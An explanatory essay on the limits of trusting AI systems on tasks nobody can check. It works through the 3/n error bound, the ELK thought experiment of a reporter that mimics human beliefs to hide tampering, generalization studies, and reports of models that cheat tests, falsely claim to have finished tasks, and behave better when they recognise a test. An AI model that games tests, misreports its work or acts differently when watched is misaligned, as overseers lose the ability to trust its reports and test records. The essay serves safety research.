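For many of the tasks people would most like to give to AI, nobody can reliably judge the steps a system takes or the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Their main example is deciding whether the next generation of AI is safe to release. People disagree about such questions, and on some of them human judgement is systematically wrong. A system's success on tasks people can check may lead them to trust it with fuzzy tasks too.

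### What three thousand correct answers show

If a system's error rate is p, its chance of getting n independent tasks right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n correct answers and no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about

3/n

An observer who has checked 3,000 answers and found no mistakes can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the observer would need to check three million answers and find no mistakes.

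Reliability on checked tasks extends to other tasks only if the checked tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. An observer who has checked some of an AI's sums can generalize to tomorrow's sums because they had the same chance of being in the sample. Tasks that nobody can check had no chance of being included. Telephone polls have the same weakness, since calling more people gives pollsters no direct evidence of how people without telephones will vote.

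Suppose a share u of a system's work is uncheckable, and its error rate is e on the checkable part and f on the rest. Its overall error rate is

(1 − u)e + uf

If u is 10% and e is 0.1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%. Checking more answers can make the estimate of e more precise, but it doesn't narrow the possible range of f.

A rule would give people a reason to expect f to be low. Anyone who knew that a machine was doing school addition could trust it with numbers far longer than any they had tested. So it matters in practice whether reliability shows that a machine follows a rule. But Kripke's quus is a different function that matches addition on every sum anyone has tried, and a well-known thought experiment about AI describes two systems that differ only on tasks people can't check.

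### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief steal the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

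The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict that footage correctly. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. They compare like this:

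| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and nobody could tell | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two kinds of case can be in the training data, because people have to know the answer to supply it. Both reporters answer all of those cases correctly. If some of the training answers are wrong, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

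Better data would expose more unreliable reporters, but not all of them. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the true answers. That would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer. But a reporter that imitates a very careful observer, who thinks of every trick a person could invent, would still pass, and would go wrong only when the AI used a trick no person could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues also consider having other AI systems teach people more about the world, but find the same difficulty with whatever lies beyond what people manage to learn.

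One reason to expect the honest reporter, or direct translator, is that it may be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to find where the predictor represents the diamond. But the size of the translator, unlike that of the simulator, depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as a vast arrangement of atoms, defining "a diamond" in those terms may be very complicated. Simplicity might therefore favour the translator in a weak system but the simulator in a powerful one.

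Speed might also favour the translator, since the predictor has already worked out what happened, while the simulator has to work out what a person would think. But imitating a person may be quick on the questions used in training, and searching an enormous predictor may be slow. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection weaker than the others, and think that well-chosen difficult training questions might still make honest answers take less computation.

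Another proposal is to compare answers across cases. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but in one a fake screen in front of the camera later tears. If a reporter mentions the theft only when the screen tears, the inconsistency shows that it is dishonest. But a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

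None of this shows that the human simulator is likely. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could imagine a failure. One contributor to the discussion in *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge* objects to assuming that training finds whatever would earn the most reward. Training strengthens the computations that produced rewarded answers, so an honest reporter might develop first and stay, even if the people giving rewards can't always recognize honesty. This is a reasonable objection to confidently predicting dishonesty, but it makes the result depend on how training went, which an observer can't determine from a list of correct answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the choice between the two reporters to a coin toss.

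Researchers have begun to read what a model represents without training it to give answers that people approve of. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a 2026 method from Anthropic uses one model to turn another's internal activations into text and a second to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations match the originals, so a description gets no direct advantage from being convincing to people. However, a text can be useful for reconstruction and still be partly false, and for the most important questions nobody would have an independent way to check it.

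### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers can test a milder version of the question by training models on easy problems and trying them on hard ones. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that training on easy problems did not always help models solve harder ones, but that models trained to grade solutions to easy problems could also grade solutions to harder ones.

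Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that these studies had measured difficulty badly, because they relied largely on what people find hard. Kordi and colleagues took the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula that examiners use for school tests:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and an 88% chance on one that is 2 points easier. The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

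Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On one large set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on the neighbouring groups but did badly on the harder half. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes made a model worse. This happened in both directions, so good results on very hard problems did not guarantee good results on easy ones. The models had at most 14 billion weights and learned by copying model answers, so the results may not apply to much larger models trained by trial and error.

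Human ideas of difficulty were again a poor guide to what is hard for models. School grade, question length and experts' ratings had little or no relation to questions' difficulty for models. Which tasks are uncheckable depends on people's abilities, so a task that no person can check might be easy for a model, or far harder than any task it has been checked on.

Results from studies of reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems got 97.5% right at that level and 32.5% at the hardest. Some of that drop is simply due to the problems being harder. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level than models trained on the three easiest, which is better evidence. It is also more encouraging about generalizing from hard problems to easy ones than Kordi and colleagues' results.

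*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that nearly every training method tested on easy problems also improved results on harder ones, and that reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, such as ordinary language instead of code, the training helped little or made results worse. A person who had learned a rule for scheduling tasks would expect to apply it in either form. So a model can apply what it has learned to harder problems and still fail when problems vary in a way the checked ones didn't.

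The quality of the checks matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models trained with very few examples, with rewards that were sometimes wrong, or with substitute rewards that needed no answer key. Under all three conditions, models that had first studied worked examples with explicit reasoning learned skills that carried over to new problems, while models that had studied the same questions without the reasoning did not. Two models with similar scores on checked tasks might therefore differ in how well they learn where checks are poor, depending on their earlier training.

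In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. They suggest two substitutes for direct measurement. Researchers could choose tasks that only experts can check, have non-experts supervise the model, and then have experts evaluate its work. Or they could use research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, so that the researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them.

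Harder mathematics still has right answers, but when someone judges a body of research, there may be no right answer that anybody can look up. Some people expect that training on more and more kinds of checkable task will eventually produce good judgement on the rest, and they can point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad even if they can't define it, so developers could train models on human opinions of their writing. On this account, models didn't learn to write well by training on mathematics.

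Training on human opinions is also risky where those opinions are unreliable. Suppose a model's research reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove all 80 and leave the other 20. The model would be much better, but the reviewers would find no mistakes, and any limit on the error rate they calculated with the 3/n rule would cover only the mistakes they can see.

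A model's record on tasks it can do may also be weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks it can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The developers could measure this form of reward hacking only because they knew the tasks were impossible.

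### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. That is a safe assumption for a pocket calculator, but language models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to identify which records of conversations and agents' work came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The models' discrimination scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's earlier ones.

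That measures what models can recognize when asked. It doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer. Models also don't always mention it when they recognize a test. *AI safety at the frontier* reports that Anthropic used the method that turns activations into text and found signs of recognition above background noise in 10 of 16 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and that in seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested.

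Several studies have found that models behave better when they recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarizes work by Goodfire and the AI Security Institute that found newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

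The effect can change from one version of a model to the next. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

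OpenAI has found a difference in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and true and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models did worse in tests partly because they had guessed the tests' purpose wrongly.

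Developers don't yet consistently report how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that internal evidence linked recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these figures do not show whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much.

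A test record may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use. People can correct for this by checking a random sample of the model's real work afterwards, as OpenAI has started to do in its comparisons, but only if it is work they can check.

### Why people trust doctors and telescopes

People could fairly reply that they often rely on things they can't check. Patients follow a surgeon's advice, astronomers believe their instruments, and everyone trusts memories of events that left no other trace. If that is reasonable, refusing to trust an AI with an excellent record looks like a double standard.

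Memory is the hardest case to answer. Nobody can test their memory as a whole, because they would have to remember the results, so some of our trust in it can't come from a track record. But nobody can do without memory, whereas people can choose whether to rely on a particular AI system, as they can with a surgeon or an instrument. With surgeons and instruments, they usually have evidence that goes beyond what they can check themselves.

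Some of that evidence comes from questions that can only be settled later. A patient can't judge a surgeon's diagnosis on the day, but over the years other doctors, operations and post-mortems show whether the surgeon's judgement is good. Science works the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They had shared the mistake for decades, but in physics, experiments could eventually expose it. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

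AI systems can build records like these, in some ways faster than people can. A model could attempt hundreds of research questions whose answers came out after its training ended, and researchers could grade its attempts within days. But such a record includes only questions that have been settled. Developers also replace models often, so a model that makes a twenty-year forecast will be replaced long before anyone can check it, and its successor may have quite different weaknesses. And for some decisions, such as releasing a dangerous system, it is not acceptable to wait and find out who was right.

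People can trust a process much further when they know how it works. In 1609 Venetian senators looked through Galileo's telescope and saw ships that were still too far away to see with the naked eye. They could confirm the sightings by waiting for the ships to come closer. The following winter Galileo found the moons of Jupiter, which nobody could check that way. But lenses bend light from a ship and from a planet in the same way, so the check on the ships was also evidence for the moons. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Its procedure is understood well enough to explain why it gets new sums right. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model assesses whether a piece of research is sound.

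It is easy to overestimate how strongly agreement supports an answer. If three doctors each misdiagnose 10% of patients and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about only one patient in a thousand. If three copies of a model have the same 10% error rate, but half of their mistakes come from a flaw in the weights they share, all three will be wrong at least 5% of the time, fifty times as often. Models from different companies share fewer flaws, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

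Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem when AI systems do safety research. Ten papers might each conclude that a new model is safe, and together look like overwhelming evidence, even though all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists once did about the aether, but AI systems also share weights and training, and they can produce far more papers than anyone has time to compare.

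People can try to break a task they can't check into parts they can. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue about a conclusion until they reach a single disputed point, and a person judges that point. This works well for a chain of deductions, in which one wrong step is enough to refute the conclusion. But some parts of a safety assessment are themselves matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Someone also has to combine the parts, allowing for mistakes they might share. Breaking up the task still helps if people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard how often that is true in safety research as an open question.
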